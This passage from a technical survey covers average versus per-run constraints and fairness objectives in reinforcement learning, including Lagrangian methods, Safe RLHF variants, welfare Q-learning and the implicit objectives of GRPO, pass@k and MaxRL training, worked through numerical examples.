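Most learning algorithms enforce a limit d on expected cost through a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price. With C as the total cost of a run, the agent maximises

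E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

Training alternates between improving the policy with the Lagrange multiplier held fixed and updating the multiplier. The multiplier rises when expected cost is above the limit d and falls, though never below zero, when expected cost is below d.

With λ fixed, this is an ordinary objective with reward R − λC, so the conflict disappears, as it did with frozen weights in the fairness example. In the budget example, any λ between 4 and 10 produces the best plan, because incurring a unit of cost is then worthwhile in A but not in B. Applying the limit afresh in A and B is equivalent to setting λ to 10 in A and 4 in B.

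If the limit is lowered to 0.25, the best plan is to spend half a unit in A, for an expected reward of 2.5. Only a Lagrange multiplier of 10 is compatible with this plan, but at that value the agent is indifferent between all amounts in A. At any lower value it spends a whole unit there, and at any higher value it spends nothing.

Suppose the price starts at 9.9 and each round of training adds expected cost minus the limit. The agent first spends a unit in A, so expected cost is 0.5 and the price rises to 10.15. In the next round it spends nothing, and the price falls back to 9.9. Training alternates forever between a policy that costs twice the limit and one that earns nothing. The average over rounds is correct, but the last policy is not, as in the two-room example.

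*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the optimal Lagrange multipliers can reveal little about the optimal policy. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

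A designer could try to produce this behaviour by giving a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a reward equal to a site's weight for each step at that site. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. So no choice of weights makes the required policy better than every policy that breaks the limits.

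One remedy is to include the multipliers in the state. During training, the agent learns how to act for every combination of multiplier values, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After training, the system keeps updating the multipliers while the agent acts. If the agent has spent too little time at a site, the multiplier for that site tracks the shortfall and rises until the agent goes there.

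Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour then meets every requirement in the long run, with probability one, and earns close to the best possible reward. This assumes, among other things, that some policy meets every requirement by a margin. In a simulation with four regions, which the agent had to visit at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 test runs met the requirements. The guarantee applies to one long deployment, so for a task as short as the budget example, the system would have to carry the price over from one run to the next.

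Keeping a trained response for every penalty weight also avoids a delay. On the three-place task, a policy trained together with its penalty weights took about 8,000 further training runs to switch after a weight had passed the critical value, and the weight kept rising in the meantime. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lag as the main cause of oscillation. The penalty is too weak at first and then overshoots, so the policy swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

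They add a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect immediately. In the budget example with a limit of 0.25, a penalty on (E[C] − 0.25)² would break the tie at a price of 10, because only spending half a unit in A avoids the penalty. But it would also make the objective nonlinear in expected cost again, and an agent that reapplied the penalty on reaching A would spend only a quarter of a unit. Zhang and colleagues use the penalty differently, with a separate constraint and price for each state, so allowance from one state cannot be used in another. They store the prices in a neural network and prove that training converges under standard assumptions.

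### Limits on every run

A designer can avoid trading between branches by limiting the cost of each run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that some tasks need this, since landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be enough. Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit, and after each step with cost l it becomes

z′ = (z − l)/γ,

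where γ is the discount factor for costs. This is the stock of Ávila Pires and colleagues, with costs counted as negative rewards. If z falls below zero, the agent incurs a very large penalty at every later step.

The Bellman equation holds for this larger state, so any standard algorithm can learn the task. The agent only has to track how much of its own budget it has used, whereas in Chow and Pavone's recursion the limit depends on other branches. Sootla and colleagues can also train one policy for many limits by varying the initial budget during training. An exact guarantee would require an infinite penalty, so a large finite one gives only an approximate solution.

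In the budget example, a limit of 0.5 on every run leads the agent to spend half a unit in either state, for an expected reward of 3.5. The agent behaves the same way when the average limit is applied afresh, but under the per-run limit the first self has no better plan that meets the limit. The designer gives up 1.5 in expected reward for a guarantee about each run. If costs came only in whole units, the agent could never spend anything, so the loss would be larger.

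Haviv favoured limits that apply to every run, which would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. In Haviv's example, however, no policy can satisfy such a limit, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only to the regions that the agent's decisions affect. The agent then plans to take b and still takes it on arrival at y.

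That makes the plan consistent but raises the average time in bad states to 15%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. If a regulator caps total pollution, pollution that the agent could not prevent still counts. If the limit is meant to prevent undue risk-taking, there is less reason to make the agent compensate for bad luck elsewhere.

### Averaging harm over prompts

Developers of language models face the same choice between average and individual limits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the language model for answers that this second model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the feedback between a reward model, which scores an answer's helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores its harmfulness, with costs above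 zero counting as unsafe.

They wanted the cost to be at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they instead limited the expected cost over prompts and answers, with an adjustable safety margin. Training uses a multiplier that rises when the average cost is too high.

Here the prompt replaces the coin. A model that maximises helpfulness under this limit should accept harm on the prompts where doing so adds the most helpfulness, just as the agent uses its budget in A. Those may be the prompts that matter most for safety. In one example from *Safe RLHF*, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the fuller answer ranks above the refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

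Negative costs make the problem worse, because very safe answers can then offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If a model's answers to two prompts cost −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although the second answer is unsafe.

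Their alternative, RePO, replaces the cost C in the penalty with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. The two answers above then have an average penalty of 2.5. If the average of max(C, 0) must be zero, every answer must be safe, and a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset an unsafe answer to another. The requirement stays the same if the model applies the limit again after reading a prompt.

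Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small language models, using the cost model from *Safe RLHF* to judge the answers.

| Model and training | Average cost | Share of safe answers | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
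| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

On Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was well within the limit, yet almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO produced a larger share of safe answers, but it also reduced the average cost much further, so this result is weaker evidence about compensation. The Alpaca results are stronger evidence because the average costs were similar, yet RePO reduced the share of unsafe answers from 9.4% to 3.9%.

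In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the average limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer, but training with RePO did. RePO may also preserve helpfulness better because it does not reward making a safe answer still safer. But it caps the penalty's weight during training, so the reward for a sufficiently helpful unsafe answer can still exceed the penalty.

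### What the stronger guarantees cover

A model can also meet a limit on average cost in training and then exceed it in use. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts held back from training. They compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. To make passing more likely, they add a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost during training.

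In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. In single trials at each of five limits, it met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold if people adapt their requests to evade detection.

The test also limits only the average cost, so answers with low costs can offset answers with high ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average cost is about −2.35, so the model would pass a test with a limit of zero even though half its answers exceed that limit.

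In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a maximum as Peng and colleagues do, but apply it outside the expectation, with a penalty that is a fixed multiple of max(E[C] − d, 0). Fixing the multiple removes the oscillation. In the budget example with a limit of 0.25, any fixed multiple above 10 would make half a unit in A the unique best choice. But safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, since the penalty is zero whenever the average is at most d. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation, and argue that a limit on every answer would require optimising against the worst possible response, which is brittle.

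Pandit and colleagues limit the offsetting somewhat by using cost scores between 0 and 1. Any guarantee based on a learned cost model also depends on the accuracy of its scores, which they question. For example, the cost model from *Safe RLHF* gave an unsafe rating to a reply that told a novelist a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

Other methods look at the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model's costs with a reference model's at each quantile, from the safest answers to the most harmful. Ideally the new model's cost would be lower at every quantile, but the method requires only that the improvements add up to a minimum amount, and it counts quantiles that get worse as zero. If the reference model's costs are −1 and 5, a model with costs of −11 and 6 would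 show a large total improvement even though its worst answers are more harmful. Giving more weight to the most harmful quantiles reduces this risk. In the paper's experiments, the method remained competitive in helpfulness and produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit how many examples may get worse, though for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. At most 5% of a set of safe answers may lose more than 0.1 in log-probability compared with the original model. Because a count of failures has no useful gradient, they replace it with a stricter, smoother condition. With the settings in their main experiments, this condition limits the average loss to 0.005, counting gains as zero so that they cannot offset losses on other examples. The method beat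 existing defences when half the fine-tuning data was harmful. The 5% limit is still an average, so the permitted failures can all fall on one kind of prompt.

Intermediate policies can also do harm if people see their answers during training, and *Safe RLHF* gives no guarantee about them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs meets the harmlessness constraints, including the slightly altered policies it uses to estimate gradients. Training must start from a policy that already meets the constraints. Because they apply to a policy's expected cost, individual answers may still be unsafe.

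Developers can also set the trade-off after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against harm while it generates answers. With this kind of system, the operator can wait until the model is in use to choose between an average limit and a separate limit for each prompt. If the operator sets one penalty weight on harm for all prompts, the system follows a single plan that allows more harm on some prompts in exchange for less on others. If the operator recalculates the weight for each prompt to meet the same limit, the system behaves like the agent that uses half a unit in both A and B.

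## Fairness on average and fairness in each run

With fairness objectives, as with limits on cost, the question is whether a good result in one run can make up for a bad result in another. Suppose an agent serves several users, so the return R of a run is a list with one entry per user, and a utility function u turns this list into a score. As before, the scalarised expected return, u(E[R]), is the score of the users' average returns over all runs, and the expected scalarised return, E[u(R)], is the average of the scores of individual runs.

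Researchers call u a welfare function when it measures how well a group of users is doing. One example is the smallest return in the group. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n users' returns. Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. Returns of 3 and 1 have the same total as returns of 2 and 2, but their Nash welfare is 1.73 instead of 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the Gini welfare of 3 and 1 is 1.6, also compared with 2.

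### One good and two users

Suppose a fair coin sets the state, and the agent can then give 1 to either of two users or 0.4 to each. Welfare is the square root of the product of the two returns.

| Plan | Average returns | Welfare of the averages | Welfare in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 on heads, user 2 on tails | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 to both | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scalarised expected return favours serving one user at a time, and the expected scalarised return favours giving 0.4 to both.

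Work on dividing goods makes a similar distinction. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) calls a rule fair ex ante if it is fair in expected utilities, and fair ex post if it is fair in every possible outcome. Giving each arriving good to a random user is exactly fair ex ante. In that model, randomising cannot improve an ex-post guarantee, because some deterministic rule can always match it. The expected scalarised return is less strict than ex-post fairness, because a high score in one run can offset a low score in another.

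Suppose the agent maximises the welfare of average returns but solves the problem again after the coin lands heads. If it cannot randomise, giving 1 to either user now scores 0 and giving 0.4 to both scores 0.4, so it abandons its plan. It would do better to choose before seeing the coin.

If the agent may randomise, it flips another coin to decide who gets the 1, because that again scores 0.5. Machina's 1989 paper describes the same case with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat but prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself, which violates the independence axiom. After one child wins the toss, the other can point out that their mother still prefers a toss to handing over the treat.

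One extra toss does no harm, because each child still has an even chance if the mother tosses again whoever wins. But the same argument applies after every toss. If each toss used up a tenth of the remaining good, an agent that solved the problem again after each toss would always toss again, since an average of 0.45 of what remains for each user is better than 0.4. After seven extra tosses, less than half the good would be left. An agent that foresaw this would immediately give each user 0.4.

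Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that the mother should stop after one toss. If she tosses again after heads, the child who lost has an overall chance of three quarters and the winner only one quarter. But this holds only if she would not toss again after tails. If she always tosses again, the overall chances stay equal. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention that the winner owns the treat once the coin has landed, which is a reason to stop even in this case. An agent can act on that reason only if it remembers the toss and treats the result as binding.

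### Why whole goods are harder to divide

For the scalarised expected return, the best plan is a convex problem over occupancies, as with other concave objectives. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this to compute fair policies for minimum, Gini and Nash welfare. They also show that Nash welfare is the only one of the three that satisfies four conditions:

- The score rises if one user gains and nobody loses.
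- Comparisons between policies depend only on the ratios of each user's returns.
- Swapping the users' names changes nothing.
- The score varies continuously as occupancies are mixed.

They prove that any measure meeting these conditions ranks policies the same way Nash welfare does, provided that each state offers at least four actions. The result depends mostly on the condition on ratios, which means that counting one user's deliveries in dozens cannot change which policy is fairest, as it can under minimum or Gini welfare. But all four conditions concern expected returns, so they don't justify averaging over runs.

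When the transition probabilities are unknown, Mandal and Gan's bound on the total shortfall during learning grows exponentially with the number of users for Nash welfare, but not for the other two objectives. Much of this growth comes from measuring Nash welfare as the product of returns, which can be as large as Hⁿ for n users and H steps. As a share of that maximum, the bound grows only in proportion to n.

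Optimising for fairness in each run is much harder than optimising for fairness on average. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, so for some constant factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within that factor of the best unless P = NP. Their proof uses a deterministic task in which the agent passes through one state per item and gives each item to one user.

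The difficulty comes from having to find a split that is equal within a run. If two users both value three items at 5, 3 and 2, the agent maximises Nash welfare in a run by giving one user the item worth 5 and the other user the remaining two. Finding such a split is the number puzzle that made mean-variance planning hard. The agent can maximise the welfare of average returns without any search by tossing a coin for each item, which gives both users 5 on average.

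An agent scored on each run also needs memory. In an example from Fan and colleagues, chance first gives 1 to one of n users. The agent then reaches the same state regardless of who received it, and chooses one user to leave out while giving 1 to all the others. An agent that remembers the lucky user leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. A stationary policy guesses right one time in n, and every wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/n. A stationary policy that chooses uniformly at random still gives every user an average return of 1, so it is optimal by the scalarised expected return, even though with ten users someone gets nothing in 90% of runs.

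### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adapts Q-learning to store a list of expected future returns, one per user, for each state and action. To update an entry, it finds the next action whose list has the highest welfare and uses that list in the update. When the agent acts, it adds the rewards each user has already received to each action's list and picks the action whose total has the highest welfare, which gives priority to users who have received little so far.

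The algorithm scores expected future returns, so it can miss the objective when future outcomes are random. Suppose the agent chooses between giving 0.4 to both users and a gamble that gives 1 to one of them at random. The stored expected returns for the gamble are 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent gambles, and welfare is 0 in every run because one user gets nothing. In effect, the agent maximises the welfare of averages afresh at each step, as a naive agent does, while taking the past into account.

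Fan and colleagues' proof that the stored values always converge assumes that each update brings any two tables closer together. This assumption fails when two actions are nearly tied, because a small change can switch the list that the algorithm passes back. Suppose an agent gives 1 to either of two users at every step, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the table's values imply that later steps will favour user 1, serving user 2 now looks better, and vice versa. With full updates, the list passed back eventually alternates between about (1.33, 0.67) and (0.67, 1.33). A small learning rate averages out this alternation, as in Cao and Wang's example of policy iteration that cycles. Even when the values converge, Fan and colleagues do not guarantee that the resulting behaviour is optimal.

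The method nevertheless did well in two simulated tasks. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time and each route counts as a user. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total return. A learner that maximised a weighted sum had the highest total return but the lowest Nash welfare, because it served the short routes and no choice of weights made it serve every route. Switching every 227 steps between policies trained for single routes came close to Welfare Q-learning, but finding that interval took a separate search. Using Welfare Q-learning's learned table without the memory of past rewards did worse on both measures.

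In the second task, the agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random on a grid. Welfare Q-learning again had the highest Nash welfare, while the weighted-sum learner mostly neglected swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword from 10 to 50, the weighted-sum learner switched to swords and ignored gems, while Welfare Q-learning kept roughly the same balance. The main practical drawback of Welfare Q-learning was that it learned more slowly as the number of users grew.

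### How many runs make an average

A policy optimised for average returns may run only a few times. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem, distinguishing the state visits expected over infinitely many runs from those observed in n runs. If the objective has a bounded slope, a policy optimised for infinitely many runs falls short of the best policy for n runs by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the loss can be largest for a single run.

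The difference can disappear quickly, as the example with two users shows. The table gives the expected welfare of the users' average returns over n runs, with a new coin toss in each run. The last column is for an agent that remembers which user it served in the previous run and serves the other one next.

| Runs | One user, chosen by the coin | 0.4 to both | One user, in alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
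| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.404 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Serving one user at a time does better from the fourth run onward if a coin flip picks the user, and from the second if the agent remembers whom it has served. In practice, a moderate number of runs may therefore be enough for fairness, even without equal treatment in each run.

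Mutti and colleagues tested the single-run case in three small tasks. In one, the agent had six steps to divide its time evenly among three states. The best single-run policy used its memory and succeeded every time. The best infinite-run policy chose at random in all three states, so some runs were uneven. The single-run policy also did better in a risk-averse investment task, and in an imitation task it matched the expert's visits exactly in every run. However, the best single-run policy may depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. When the objective depends only on returns, a running total for each user is enough.

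### Choosing by timescale

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends the expected scalarised return when the outcome of each episode matters, and the scalarised expected return when the average over many episodes matters. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a power plant. The paper recommends scoring the average if regulations cap the plant's emissions over a year, and scoring each day if the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit. But a year is only 365 days, and if the designer treats it as one run, the annual cap becomes a limit on each run.

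Scoring each run is not always the more cautious choice. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, the utility is the sum of the squared returns, and one lottery has a one-in-ten chance of a very high return. When each outcome is scored separately, this lottery averages 19.4 and a steadier one averages 19. When the average returns are scored instead, it gets 12 and the steadier one gets 18. Squaring gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, so the shape of the utility function matters as much as whether it is applied before or after averaging.

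In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that one problem may need several criteria at once. For example, a toxic substance can harm a worker through a single large dose, the total over a month, or the average over years, so a schedule that is safe on one timescale may be dangerous on another.

In one simulation, three workers shared three tasks of differing toxicity for 30 days. The learner that scored each month rotated the workers and kept every worker's monthly dose near the threshold of 400. The learner that scored long-run averages protected the two most skilled workers and "sacrificed" the third. A learner that combined daily, monthly and long-run scores put the third worker on the most toxic task even more often.

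The sacrifice comes from the utility function, under which further harm to a badly exposed worker barely lowers the score, so this experiment doesn't show that averaging caused it. Each worker's score is close to 1 well below the threshold of 400, 0.5 at the threshold and close to 0 well above it. Keeping all three workers near 400 therefore scores about 1.5. Leaving the third worker on the most toxic task all month, with the other two well below 400, scores about 1.9, whether the utility function is applied to each month or to the long-run average. The monthly learner apparently missed this better-scoring schedule.

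### Scoring runs and averages together

A designer can also apply one function to each run and another to the averages. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, write the objective as

G(E[F(R)]),

where F scores each run, possibly with several numbers, and G combines the expected scores. If G is linear, this is an expected scalarised return. If F leaves the returns unchanged, it is a scalarised expected return.

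Their algorithm adds the running totals to the state and rewards each step by the change in F. When G is concave, the problem becomes convex over occupancies in the larger state space, whatever the shape of F. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and keeps its policy close to them, so the runs must also cover the relevant running totals.

In a taxi task with two groups of passengers, Kim and colleagues varied a parameter that shifts the concern for fairness from each run to the average. The taxi served both groups in every episode under per-run fairness, but only one randomly chosen group per episode under average fairness. After three deliveries to the first group, the policy for per-run fairness switched to the second, the policy for average fairness stayed with the first, and an intermediate policy chose between them at random. In a navigation task with three goals, average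 fairness gave higher expected returns, but the returns varied much more between runs.

The intermediate objectives keep some of the gain in the average while limiting the spread. They are still time-inconsistent because G remains a nonlinear function of expectations.

### Whom an average compensates

The case for fairness on average is strong when the same people return run after run and sharing is wasteful. In the example with two users, taking turns gives each an average of 0.5, which is 25% more than the 0.4 each gets when they share. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness in expectation by treating a single allocation as a decision that someone makes many times.

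There is also a case for applying u to the expected return when a decision happens only once and the good cannot be divided. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin between two people for such a good is fairer than giving it to one of them outright. The expected scalarised return is the same for both options, provided that u treats the two people alike, because every possible outcome has the same score. Bradley and Stefánsson defend the coin toss by arguing that a chance of receiving the good has value in itself. A one-off decision is therefore not automatically a reason to score each run.

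Fairness in each run matters more when the good can be shared and different people receive it each time. Suppose a system divides nursing time between two beds, and new patients arrive every night. A policy that picks one bed at random each night and cares only for that patient treats the beds equally on average. But every night the other patient goes without care, and extra care for the next patient in that bed doesn't help the one who was neglected. Fan and colleagues score each run to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode.

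Scoring each run also removes the agent's reason to change its plan partway through. In the example with two users, the agent prefers giving each user 0.4, before the coin lands and after. In longer tasks, its preferences stay consistent only if it keeps a record of what each user has received. If it loses that record halfway through, it will treat a user who has received nothing the same as one who has received plenty.

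## Language models trained on nonlinear functions of their success rate

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by training it on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected return on a prompt is then p, the probability that the model answers correctly. Several common training methods maximise the average over prompts of some increasing function f(p), although their designers usually chose the update rule to reduce noise. This objective averages over the model's answers to each prompt, applies f to the result, and then averages over prompts.

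### How the update rule sets the objective

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives f from how a method weights its samples. The methods it studies draw several answers to a prompt, weight each answer according to which ones were correct, and change each answer's log-probability in proportion to its weight. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the weight is the reward. The average update is then ∇p, the gradient of the success rate, so f(p) = p.

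Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, subtracts the mean reward of the sampled answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so with many samples the average update is close to ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The gradient of a function f(p) is f′(p)∇p, so GRPO approximately maximises the function with slope 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 arcsin √p. The table below omits the factor of 2 because it only rescales the updates.

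Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages the updates over the correct ones, whereas REINFORCE divides by the total number of samples. Rejection sampling therefore amounts to dividing the REINFORCE update by the success rate p, so its objective f(p) is close to log p.

Other methods train directly for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

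| Method | f(p) | Weight f′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | 1/(2√(p(1 − p))) | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 1/p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Pass@8 training | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 8(1 − p)⁷ | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. GRPO gives equal weight to a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and one it solves 90% of the time. The logarithm gives the harder prompt nine times as much weight, and pass@8 gives it almost five million times as much.

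With a limited number of samples, rejection sampling only approximates the logarithm, because it often finds no correct answer to a hard prompt and skips it. With 16 samples, a prompt with success rate p = 0.01 gets a weight of about 15 instead of 100. Sampling until a correct answer appears would target the logarithm exactly, but it takes 1/p attempts on average.

### When the function makes a difference

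For a single prompt, f is an increasing function of one expected return, so the same policy is best for every such f and step-by-step planning still works. The choices of earlier and later tokens therefore don't conflict.

This argument depends on right-or-wrong rewards. For rewards with more than two levels, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) generalizes pass@k to the expected best reward among k attempts, which depends on more than the mean reward. Suppose each attempt starts with a tool call that fails half the time, for a reward of 0. If the call works, the model can take a sure 5 or a gamble with equal chances of 8 and 0. With two attempts, the expected best reward from the start is 3.75 if the model always takes the 5 and 3.5 if it always gambles. But if the model applied the same objective after a successful call, as if it had two new attempts from there, the expected best reward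 would be 5 for the sure option and 6 for gambling.

With right-or-wrong rewards and many prompts, a flexible enough model can maximise every f at once by answering every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer any f to p itself, though they note that the choice may affect how training proceeds.

Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so getting better at one can mean getting worse at another. Suppose a model can reach success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts, or 0.5 and 0.4 instead. The objectives that REINFORCE and GRPO maximise are higher for 0.9 and 0.1, while the average logarithm of the success rate and the average pass@8 are higher for 0.5 and 0.4.

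*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how pass@k training can lower the success rate of single attempts (pass@1). On any one prompt, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction. But pass@k gives most of the weight to hard prompts, and if updates that help those prompts hurt the easier ones, average pass@1 can fall.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, for pass@8 and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% on average, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two measures were slightly aligned at the start but conflicted from the first checkpoint onward.

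The function f also matters when a model cannot tell two problems apart. Suppose the problems are equally common, and answer A is correct for one and answer B for the other. With one try, always answering A and choosing between A and B at random both succeed half the time. If the model has two tries and only one must be correct, always answering A still succeeds half the time, but choosing at random on each try succeeds three quarters of the time, because both tries are wrong only a quarter of the time.

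A conflict between earlier and later tokens can return here because the objective now combines two success rates, as the fairness objectives do. Suppose the model first picks one of two methods at random, one leading to A and the other to B. It can still switch to the other answer afterwards, but switching causes an error one time in ten. Measured before the method is picked, never switching is best and scores 0.75. If the model applied the two-try objective afresh after picking a method, never switching would score only 0.5 and switching half the time about 0.72, so it would randomise again. Measured before the method is picked, switching half the time also scores about 0.72, which is lower than the 0.75 for never switching.

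### Training on the logarithm

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for the logarithm. Ordinary classifiers learn by maximising the log-probability of the correct label, and the paper applies the same principle to the probability of a correct answer. It uses the expansion

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k,

where k runs from 1 upward and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. The gradient of log p is therefore a sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the pass@1 term.

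The paper's method, MaxRL, differs from GRPO only in dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. With N samples per prompt, its average update includes the terms up to pass@(N − 1). More samples therefore bring the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

Image classification allows a comparison with exact training on the logarithm of the success rate, because that is what standard classifier training does. In one test, a ResNet-50 network started from random weights on ImageNet, with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the right class. REINFORCE made almost no progress, but MaxRL came close to standard classifier training when it drew at least 1,024 samples per image.

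Two further experiments compared MaxRL with GRPO and with training for pass@16. One trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve mazes. The other trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, repeatedly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks.

| Training | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
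|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 41.3% | 29.3% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Pass@16 training | 74.5% | 76.7% | 30.7% | 53.6% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 92.2% | 33.2% | 60.3% | 83.4% |

MaxRL outperformed pass@16 training even when both were evaluated on pass@16. The paper suggests that combining many values of k makes better use of the training signal, but does not test this. On GSM8K, MaxRL learned more slowly than GRPO at first and overtook it after about 30 passes through the data, so a shorter experiment would have favoured GRPO.

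The largest test trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per prompt. On AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

MaxRL's advantage over GRPO was less consistent without a checker. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered by majority vote over thousands of samples, it scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME with MaxRL and 7.0% with GRPO, but on MATH-500 the scores were much closer, at 74.0% and 72.4%. On AIME 2025 they were 26.7% and 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

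These results are evidence against Davis and Recht's indifference between functions, at least for models far from answering everything correctly. MaxRL also avoided the loss of single-attempt accuracy that Barakat and colleagues found with pass@8. One likely reason is that the logarithm still gives a weight of about 1 to prompts the model usually solves, while pass@8 gives them almost none, so an update that makes the model worse at those prompts lowers MaxRL's objective much more.

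### Problems the model cannot tell apart

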